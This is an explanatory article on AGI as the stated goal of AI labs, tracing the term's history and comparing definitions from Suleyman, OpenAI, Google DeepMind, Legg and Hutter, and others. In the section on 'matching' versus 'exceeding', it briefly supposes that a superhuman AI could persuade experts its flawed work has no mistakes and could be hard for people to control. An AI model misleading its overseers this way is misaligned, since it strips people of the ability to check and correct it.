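# AGI as the organising goal of AI labs, and the dispute over its definition

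## What is AGI, and where did the idea come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad rather than specialised ability, and people usually judge it against human ability. It has no agreed definition. Under some definitions, a machine that matches most people at most mental work would qualify. The DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman gave one of the strictest definitions in 2023, under which a machine must perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans.

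The term AGI began among a small group of researchers whom most of their colleagues ignored. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models), now say they are working towards AGI, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, credits the term with steering trillions of dollars in investment. People disagree about what a machine must be able to do to count as AGI, how well it must do it, and compared with whom. They also disagree about whether it is wise for a company to aim for AGI at all, which an agreed definition would not settle.

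### Narrow and general systems

Engineers call a chess program narrow because it can beat every living grandmaster but cannot draft a letter. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will attempt almost any task a user can put in writing, from answering a tax question to writing a sonnet, though it may do some of them badly. A system's generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

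That range is a little surprising, because engineers train a language model on what looks like one narrow task, predicting the next word of a text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, thinks this task is special. Predicting text well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Some knowledge of chemistry, for example, helps in predicting how a paragraph on chemistry continues. Since people write about nearly everything, a model that gets good at continuing their text picks up a usable amount of nearly everything. Musser points out that humans are built differently, since brain damage can take away a person's language but leave their ability to play chess and do arithmetic intact.

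How well a system does a task (its performance level) is separate from how many tasks it can do. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models were general but, in Musser's words, "barely articulate".

Google DeepMind put these two dimensions on a grid in 2023 and called it Levels of AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), by researchers at the same company, still holds that AGI requires plenty of both. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out the grid's grades of performance. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated a world champion at the board game Go, counts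 as a narrow Virtuoso. The general systems of 2024 had only reached "Emerging", which is below all four grades.

The grid has only two columns for breadth, narrow and general, which is probably too few. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure AI systems, records Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that generality comes in degrees. They propose five levels, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered. The systems people now argue about fall somewhere between a program that plays only Go and one that can do anything a person can.

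People also switch between breadth and level of ability when they talk about AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" today mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human performance across most or all cognitive work. He defines AGI by breadth, so he thinks it arrived with the early language models. Someone who defines it by level of ability can conclude that the same models are far from AGI.

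### From the Dartmouth workshop to a book title

The ambition to build AGI is older than the term. In the proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, John McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Brockman and Sutskever quote that conjecture in *The OpenAI Mission* as the founding vision of the field, and read it as a plan to build AGI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also considers the proposal ambitious. Its topics included getting a computer to use human language, and McCarthy thought computers' limited speed and memory were a smaller obstacle than people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. Brooks adds that researchers quickly adopted the phrase "artificial intelligence" without formally defining it, which is a precedent for the current dispute over the definition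 of AGI.

Most of the successes that followed were at single tasks. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists chess, medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving as examples. By about 2000, the term "artificial intelligence" had come to cover spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"), a 2026 essay on the Chinese site Huxiu.

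Researchers who still shared the Dartmouth group's goal found it awkward to say so. Ben Goertzel, one of them, recalled in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he did his doctorate in mathematics partly to avoid the narrow AI then popular in computer science departments. He told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who even talked about building thinking machines was considered a "nutcase".

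The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, warned that self-replicating nanotechnology and advanced AI would push rival states into an unstable arms race. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can stand in wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious, or to work like a brain. Nor did Gubrud expect human level to be much of a resting place. A machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would never tire, and its owners could copy it as fast as they could manufacture the hardware, so it would probably surpass human capability from the outset. (Burnell and colleagues quote his definition in a version without the words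 "industrial or military".)

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too provocative, since narrow AI is real too. Goertzel says in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for suggestions in "2002 or so", and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001 and say Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

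Goertzel did not love the term "AGI". The obvious alternative was the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "strong AI", but that implied that everybody else's systems were weak, even one as good at chess as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. "AGI" at least recalled the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists use IQ tests to measure. Still, Goertzel finds fault with all three of its words. He objects to "general" because every real system has limits and handles some problems better than others, and to "intelligence" because nobody has a fully clear idea of what it means. Legg and a co-author had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

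In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) distinguished AGI work from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. Their definition, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. This definition launched the field, but it does not require the system to match human performance. The comparison with people, which now takes up most of the argument, appears in Gubrud's definition.

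Goertzel and an associate, Bruce Klein, then organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and a yearly conference followed from 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that at the workshop he realised how many researchers had been "secretly harboring AGI interests" for fear of damaging their reputations. He said openly that one of his main goals in building the community was to make it easier to attract money and volunteer collaborators to his projects. The label helped people raise funds and recruit well before any large company adopted it.

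### How the term became a company's purpose

Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Suleyman in 2010. That August, Hassabis told a conference audience by San Francisco Bay that he would be talking about approaches to building AGI, but hesitated before saying the term. This account comes from a magazine profile that SPE, a petroleum engineers' society, reposted.

OpenAI was founded in 2015 and made AGI its mission. In a 2019 post explaining the choice, Brockman and Sutskever conceded that progress in AI had stalled several times in sixty years. They argued that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, had changed the outlook because since 2012 it had kept producing results in one domain after another with a small set of simple tools. They concluded that it was "reasonable to start taking AGI seriously", though they found it hard to know how far away it was.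 They published the post on the day OpenAI announced a new legal structure, intended in particular to help it raise more capital, and ended their argument by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

AGI was by then an organising goal, meaning a stated aim that a lab uses to choose its research, raise money, recruit and explain itself. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which opposes the practice, uses "north-star goal" for much the same thing across the whole field. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic writes that a mission gives a company's staff a shared purpose, lets them act quickly together instead of pursuing different aims, and is "the final arbiter in our decisions".

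A company can use the same kind of aim to justify its conduct to outsiders. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), admits that some of what the company does looks weird, such as buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue. He explains it by a belief in a future of universal prosperity.

The wording also mattered legally for OpenAI. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the US tax authority can hold a nonprofit to the mission on its tax return when deciding whether it should stay tax-exempt. In the return for 2024, the last it filed as a tax-exempt body, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2026) noticed that it had dropped the word "safely". None of this proves that mission statements determine many actual decisions. Most of the accounts come from the companies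 themselves, and outsiders can seldom check them.

### Which labs use the word

OpenAI names AGI most directly but defines it in more than one way. Its *About* page describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", while its Charter describes it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI intends to build AGI itself but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. Altman uses "AGI" when stating the mission but "superintelligence" when discussing the danger of a few companies holding all the power.

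Google DeepMind is more guarded about AGI. It says its current job is to build the next generation of AI systems safely and responsibly, and describes AGI as what AI will "ultimately" become.

On its own page, Anthropic uses neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" but writes of "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems. Its legal purpose concerns "advanced AI", and Willison (2026) traces that wording to its 2021 incorporation papers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI", according to Huxiu, because he thinks "AGI" sounds too much like science fiction. He still has ambitious expectations for the technology, which he describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre.

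Other companies have switched to the term "superintelligence". Meta put the word in the name of its AI division in 2025. Suleyman went to Microsoft to lead its AI division. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) interprets Microsoft as treating AGI as a step towards a further goal.

In the autumn of 2026, "superintelligence" also came to be used much more loosely. A US executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in most official materials, and Elon Musk said that his company SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, treats the change as an effort to improve the technology's image. If "SI" replaces "AI", it presumably covers even simple systems such as spam filters, and a company's use of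 the term no longer indicates how advanced a system it is trying to build.

Something similar may be happening to "AGI". Huxiu reports that in September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that its new Astra model might mark AGI's arrival, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI was now more of a mission-level idea. A loose definition may be enough for a mission statement, but to check whether anyone has reached AGI, people need to know which tasks count and which humans the machine has to match. Fletcher and Khan observe that the companies' definitions don't specify whether it must match the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random.

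## What does Suleyman's definition demand?

In the glossary of *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book about AI and synthetic biology, Suleyman and Bhaskar say an AI counts as AGI once it can "perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". This is a high bar because it covers every cognitive skill and compares the AI with the smartest people.

### The wording, piece by piece

Because the definition requires "all" skills, a machine that beats everyone alive at 99 skills but loses at one is not AGI. The glossary does not rank the skills, so failing at reading maps would count as much as failing at long-term planning. It also does not list them, so a sceptic can always propose another.

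The book's first chapter gives a rough idea of what "cognitive skills" covers. Suleyman recalls that DeepMind set out to imitate and then outperform human abilities "from vision and speech to planning and imagination", and eventually empathy and creativity. Researchers can measure a machine's vision against a person's, but it is much less clear how anyone would show that a machine had outdone the most empathetic person alive, or who would judge. "Cognitive" presumably excludes strength and stamina, but the glossary leaves open whether it covers skills that are partly manual, such as a surgeon's.

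Taken literally, "better than" excludes a tie, which makes the definition impossible to meet because humans can already perform some tasks perfectly. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, always draw. A sensible reader would accept a draw there, but in work with no upper limit on performance, such as proving theorems or negotiating treaties, the machine has to do better than humans.

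"The smartest humans" is the vaguest phrase of the four. It could mean a fixed group, such as the hundred people with the highest general intelligence, some of whom are probably bad at comforting a friend. It more likely means whoever is best at each skill. On both readings, the machine must beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy, and no single person is both. Suppose there were just ten unrelated skills, and a person only had to be in the top tenth at each, which is still far below the best. One person in ten would qualify at any given skill, but only one in ten billion would qualify at all of them. With eight billion people alive, there might be one such person or none.

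Some of those skills may even conflict. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who points out that young children learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners, partly because their minds are changing so quickly. She thinks similar limits apply to machines. That is a reason to doubt that one design will excel at everything, but it does not rule AGI out, because engineers can put several specialised components behind a single interface.

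### Two calculations

To see how far apart the possible comparison groups are, suppose that a skill follows the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve in which most people are near the average and fewer are further out. Statisticians measure distance from the average in standard deviations, and about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of it. The last column below converts the distances to the IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points.

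| Comparison group | Standard deviations above average | On an IQ-type scale |
|---|---|---|
| Median person | 0 | 100 |
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 119 |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 135 |
| Best of a million | about 4.75 | 171 |
| Best of eight billion | about 6.3 | 195 |

The gap between the 90th percentile and the best person alive is about four times the gap between the median and the 90th percentile. Most of the human range lies between "better than most professionals" and "better than the best", though the two standards can sound close.

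These figures are only illustrative. Real skills may not follow a bell curve at the far end, and not everyone plays the violin. If a million people do, the best of them would be closer to 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. Standard deviations also don't measure engineering effort, and a program that improves quickly might cross the whole human range in a few years.

The word "all" has a separate effect. Imagine 100 skills, and a system that has a 99% chance of clearing the bar at each, with every result independent of the others. Its chance of clearing all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

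0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A system with a 99% chance of passing on each of 100 skills will probably fail at least one. To have a 90% chance of passing all 100, it would need about a 99.9% chance on each. With 1,000 skills at 99% each, the chance of passing them all drops to about one in 23,000.

Assuming the skills are independent makes the odds look worse than they would be in practice. A system that is good at algebra is probably good at geometry too, and if a system always passed or failed all the skills together, its chance of passing would be 99% however many there were. The real chance is somewhere between 37% and 99%, and probably well below 99%, because AI systems tend to be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The number 100 is also arbitrary. If an examiner split "writing" into twenty separate skills, AGI would become harder to reach even though the machine had not changed.

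### Artificial capable intelligence and the million-dollar test

A bar that high doesn't help much in describing the next few years, so the glossary also defines artificial capable intelligence (ACI), a "fast-approaching point between AI and AGI" when a system can do many complex tasks but is still far from fully general. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, complained that public debate had split between the everyday AI already in people's phones and a speculative AGI or superintelligence due "at some hazy point in the future". He thought it dangerous to ignore what would come in between, because a system well short of AGI could still do most of a company's work.

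The glossary defines ACI by its range of tasks. A press account quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* puts more weight on independence, describing programs that set goals and achieve them with little human help. Suleyman's proposed test fits the press account better than it fits the glossary definition.

Suleyman modelled his Modern Turing Test on the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which judges hold a typed conversation and guess whether they are talking to a person or a machine. He thought that language models had almost passed Turing's test, or already had, and that this had taught people little about what the models could do. In Suleyman's test, someone tells an AI to make $1 million on an online retail platform "in a few months with just a $100,000 investment". (The version in his book names Amazon, according to *Book review*, a review on the forum LessWrong.)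 The AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A human could still approve some of the steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. In 2023, Suleyman thought that the abilities AI still lacked included a reliable memory and breaking a large goal into smaller ones. He also thought that developers should probably pause before releasing anything that could pass the test.

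Suleyman's definition sets a very different standard from the one for AGI. An AI must complete a single task, reaching a set sum of money, and its ability isn't compared with anyone's. It could pass and still be useless at mathematics. The task is hard because it is long and because one bad contract can ruin a good product.

Hackaday (2023), a site for electronics hobbyists, objected that most people would fail the test, so by this measure most people aren't intelligent. The essay, however, presents the test as a measure of what a machine can achieve in the world, not of whether it is intelligent. Hackaday also suggested that a spreadsheet script that studied mutual funds might pass. Suleyman's time limit rules this out, because money growing at 7% a year takes 34 years to increase tenfold.

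It is harder to say how often an AI must succeed. If a thousand copies of a program each bet $100,000 on a trendy product, a few may reach $1 million by luck, but together they will have risked $100 million. The result also depends on the competition. Once thousands of capable AIs are selling on the same platform, they will undercut one another's prices, so a better system might fail a test that a worse one had passed earlier.

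Suleyman's dates for the test have partly slipped. The book forecast that an AI would pass with minor human help within a year, and on its own within three to five. In the essay he wrote that something like this could be "as little as two years away", which would have been mid-2025. In December 2025, according to a summary of his interview on the podcast Moonshots (2025), he expected a pass in about 2027. Agarwal (2026) reports in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* that the following month he still called ACI the next big milestone on the way to AGI. By his own account, no AI had passed the test by the early dates, but the book's forecast for a fully independent AI, which runs to 2028, was still open. By January 2026 he had also shortened the test and added the requirement that the AI make the money "legally".

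### How Suleyman's usage moved

Suleyman has kept ACI and its test much as they were, but he no longer uses "AGI" as the glossary does. The Verge's *Microsoft’s AI boss and Sam Altman disagree on what it takes* reports a December 2024 interview in which Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, described AGI as a general-purpose system that learns to "perform well across all human-level training environments". This is broader than the 2023 definition because he counted physical labour, but it sets a much lower standard of performance, because the system must perform "well" rather than "better than the smartest humans". He thought AGI might take up to ten years, and slow progress in robotics was behind much of his scepticism.

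In the same interview he said that he shied away from talk of superintelligence, but eleven months later he was leading a team named after it. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the essay that announced the team, Suleyman (2025) wrote that AGI is "often seen as" the stage when AI can "match human performance at all tasks", and that superintelligence goes far beyond it. He was reporting common usage more than defining the term himself, and he didn't hold to it firmly. In an interview that month, which The Singju Post transcribed, he called AGI a step before superintelligence but added that people use the two terms "fairly interchangeably".

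Some of this change in vocabulary probably has more to do with business than with technology. Suleyman explained in a June 2026 podcast interview, Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, that a new contract with OpenAI in October 2025 had freed Microsoft to pursue superintelligence independently. His essay came out in November 2025. He was also following other companies, which had taken up the word earlier that year.

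The strict standard remained in use under the name superintelligence. Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that the industry now used the term for AI that could learn unfamiliar work and outdo "all humans combined, at all tasks". He called this a very high bar, and it is higher than the one in his glossary, because all humans combined can run a space programme, which no individual could do alone.

By June 2026, Suleyman had lowered his standard for AGI, which he called the first rung on the ladder. When Decoder's host asked for tight definitions, he said that AGI would be "as good as most people at most things", whereas he had earlier set the bar at all things and the smartest humans. He said superintelligence would equal humans at every task, dramatically exceed them at many, and discover new knowledge by itself. That definition of superintelligence is softer than what he had told Bloomberg six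 months earlier.

His 2026 forecasts about office work are even looser. In February he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. When Decoder's host took this to mean that those people would lose their jobs, Suleyman replied that he had said tasks, not jobs. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*, treats the reply as a reversal. Suleyman did say "tasks" in the original quotation, but a lawyer's job would be very different if AI did most of its tasks.

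In December he predicted that models would exceed human-level performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge work tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, calls this slightly roomier than the February forecast. It is also a different kind of claim, because a firm may keep giving a task to a person after a model becomes better at it. Neither forecast is about AGI as the glossary defines it, since both are limited to work at a computer, stop short of "all" tasks, and do not specify whose performance counts as human level.

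### What turns on "matching" and "exceeding"

If AI matches a competent accountant, the world gets more accountancy, faster and more cheaply, and experts can still find the mistakes in its work. AI that is better than the best experts at every cognitive skill can produce results that nobody has had before, but nobody can easily check them. It is also better than the experts at finding mistakes, and at persuading people that there are none. Suleyman wrote in 2025 that he had met no one with a reassuring answer to how people could control a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are.

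The definition of AGI affects when the most serious dangers would arise. According to The Verge, Altman said in December 2024 that AGI would "matter much less" than people think, and that many of the safety concerns arise in the long period between AGI and superintelligence. That is reasonable if AGI means matching people. Under the 2023 definition there is hardly any such period, because the machine already surpasses everyone. The period might be short even under the looser definition, since a machine that only equalled a person could work without rest, and its owners could run many copies.

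The best defence of the strict bar is that no one can claim AGI early. If a company announces AGI, for publicity or some other advantage, anyone can refute the claim by naming one cognitive skill at which one living person is still better. Looser definitions are easier to stretch, since "most people at most things" lets a company choose the things. But the strict claim is almost impossible to confirm, because that would mean checking every skill against the best person in the world. The strict definition also gives little warning, since AI could reshape most office work years before meeting it, which is why Suleyman wanted a term for the stage before.

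Critics can also object that the strict bar nearly merges AGI with superintelligence. A system that met it would be in the top grade on Google DeepMind's grid, "Superhuman", which differs from the usual description of superintelligence only in that superintelligence is "far" better than the best humans. The field would then have no name for a machine that can do an ordinary professional's work, which is what Suleyman's own forecasts are about. His later usage fixes this by lowering the bar for AGI and keeping the high one for superintelligence. That is probably better, but it can mislead readers who learned the term from his book's glossary. If they hear that AGI is close, they will expect a machine that surpasses the smartest humans, while the speaker may mean one closer to a decent all-round employee.

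## How do the rival definitions differ?

Suleyman's definitions of 2023 and 2026 set very different standards, but both compare a machine's performance with people's. Most rival definitions do this too, though they differ in which tasks they include and which people they use for comparison. A few researchers think performance is the wrong thing to measure, because a machine can be good at a task and still be bad at learning a new one. People who agree about what a system can do may therefore disagree about whether it is AGI.

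### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Because "systems" is plural, a collection of specialised programs could meet the definition together even if none of them was general. "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person to steer it. The Charter does not specify which work counts or how much supervision is too much.

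Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had a similar idea in 2005. In an extract reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. His sample of jobs included financial examiner, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those, and his reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

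Nilsson's list includes a lot of physical work, but it is unclear whether the Charter covers any. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, infers that it does not, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what the Charter covers, since it came three years after the Charter was written.

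Nilsson also made his test easier to apply. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, notes in *What is AGI?* (2013) that he changed the question from whether machines do the jobs to whether they could. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip making did. Morris and colleagues make the same choice, but because laws or customs may keep a capable machine out of a job. MIRI suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each important job, but admitted that this was a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass them all.

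The word "most" in the Charter's definition could refer to workers or to wages. Suppose AI outperforms people in occupations that employ 30% of workers but pay 55% of all wages. That AI meets the definition if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by workers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses wages in his "Economic Turing Test". As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without learning that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, has arrived once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

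The work that counts as valuable also changes over time. Most people farmed in 1800, so if the Charter's definition had been written then, a fleet of self-driving tractors might meet it today. Some forecasters avoid this problem by limiting the work considered to that of a particular year. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a common threshold that requires AI to be able to do more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025.

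Morris and colleagues see the appeal of measuring intelligence by its economic value, but object that some kinds of intelligence have no clear price. Artistic creativity may produce a best-selling novel, and emotional intelligence may help someone run a company, so economic value reflects part of both, but it reflects very little of a parent's skill in calming a frightened child. Other economic definitions have even less to do with ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, mentions one that sets the threshold at $100 billion in profits, a figure from OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft.

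### Cognitive ability compared with people's

Legg, who suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" as a book title, has one of the plainest definitions. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he means a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically ...", and perhaps more. Such a machine need not do physical work, such as roofing, or match exceptional achievements, such as discovering relativity. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, concede that this wording doesn't specify which tasks or which people he means.

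Legg has since extended the idea into a scale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers all of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so even one forecaster's date for AGI can vary by several years depending on the definition.

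Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for something close to Legg's full version, a system with the whole range of abilities of the human mind. His usual reason is that the mind is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. Burnell and colleagues, who also worked at the company, write of a system with "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have". That could mean having every human capability at an ordinary level, such as being able to make up a tune, or equalling the best human work in every field, such as Bach's fugues. The first would be a much smaller achievement.

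Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. They would compare a machine with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They think a machine above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. Even if it reached the 99th percentile in all ten, they would want to look further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample of people captures everything humans can do.

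Amodei's "powerful AI" sets a much higher bar for intellectual work. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and programming. It could work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and would need no body because it could operate laboratory equipment through a computer. He also expected millions of copies to run at once, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Speed and the number of copies depend on hardware and money as well as on the model, so the same model might meet his full description in a giant data centre but not in a small one. That is reasonable for his purpose of working out how quickly AI could transform science and the economy, but less useful for judging how intelligent one system is.

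### Levels instead of a single bar

Morris and colleagues examined nine definitions of AGI and related ideas and decided that the field needed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. They based their approach on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, which let regulators discuss a car that can stay in its lane without arguing about whether it "really" drives itself.

"Levels of AGI" defines AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine needs neither consciousness nor a brain-like design. It leaves out physical tasks but includes metacognitive ones, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Unlike OpenAI's Charter, it treats autonomy separately from capability, because people may prefer to give a very capable system little freedom. The examples below come from September 2023.

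| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | Online marketplace for human piecework |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speaker | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checker | None yet |
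| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet; the name would be "artificial superintelligence" |

"Skilled adults" here means adults who have the skill in question. Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's written English only with that of literate people who are fluent in English. For specialised skills such as programming, this standard is much harder to meet than the one Burnell and colleagues propose, since most people with a secondary education can't program at all. A mediocre programmer therefore ranks near the top of the general population but only near the middle of the profession.

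A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. ChatGPT in 2023 was Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, so it ranked as Emerging overall. Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

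Suleyman's 2023 definition of AGI belongs at Level 5 of the scale by Morris and colleagues, which they call superintelligence. His wording is slightly stricter than theirs, because it covers all skills while their levels require most. Their paper lists Suleyman's name beside "Competent AGI", three levels lower, but that entry refers to his artificial capable intelligence, the stage before AGI in his own scheme.

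"Levels of AGI" places OpenAI's definition at its Exceptional level, which is debatable. "Outperform humans" could mean beating the median worker, which is the Competent level. The paper also predicts job losses at the Expert level, as machines become able to replace human labour in more industries, so a definition based on doing most economically valuable work might fit there just as well. The paper's grid is a good way to compare definitions, but somebody still has to guess what each one means before placing it.

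*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) classes the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues among the "purportedly deflationary" accounts of AGI, which start from a seemingly neutral aim such as a common language for measuring progress. Any such scheme is hard to make completely neutral because it needs a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons. That is a judgement about what matters, even if few people would object to it, and someone who cared only about scientific discovery would choose a different list.

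### The ability to learn

If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until engineers reworked it. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter use this example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

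Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a very large set, E. The terms mean the following.

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins.
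- E contains every environment whose rules a computer could run, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time. If perfect guessing would earn 1, its V is 0.5.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row are simple in this sense because a very short program can print them, while a trillion random digits are not.
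- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. It halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a complicated polynomial that also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. An intelligent agent should predict 10, and the weighting gives it a higher score for doing so.

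An example with two environments shows how strongly the weighting favours simple ones. The environment that takes 2 bits to describe has a weight of 0.25, and the one that takes 6 bits has a weight of about 0.016. An agent that earns 0.5 in both scores about 0.13. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.225, although many people would call the first agent more general.

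The formula doesn't mention humans, so in principle it could rank a thermostat, a dog and a superintelligence on one scale. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the original formula is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The formula also can't determine when a machine becomes AGI unless someone adds a threshold.

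A deeper objection, from Bennett (2025) in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, or more precisely on the idealised computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter reply that switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But a translator of just 20 bits could change a weight by a factor of about a million. Bennett points out that, with a suitable choice of computer, any software agent can come out as optimal, so the measure is less universal than its name implies.

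The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea of a universal scale and thinks researchers should measure machines on the kinds of task that matter to humans. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he compares the mind to the body. People evolved to run on the savanna and can also climb Everest and swim across lakes, but they couldn't survive unprotected on Venus. Human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Chollet therefore calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense.

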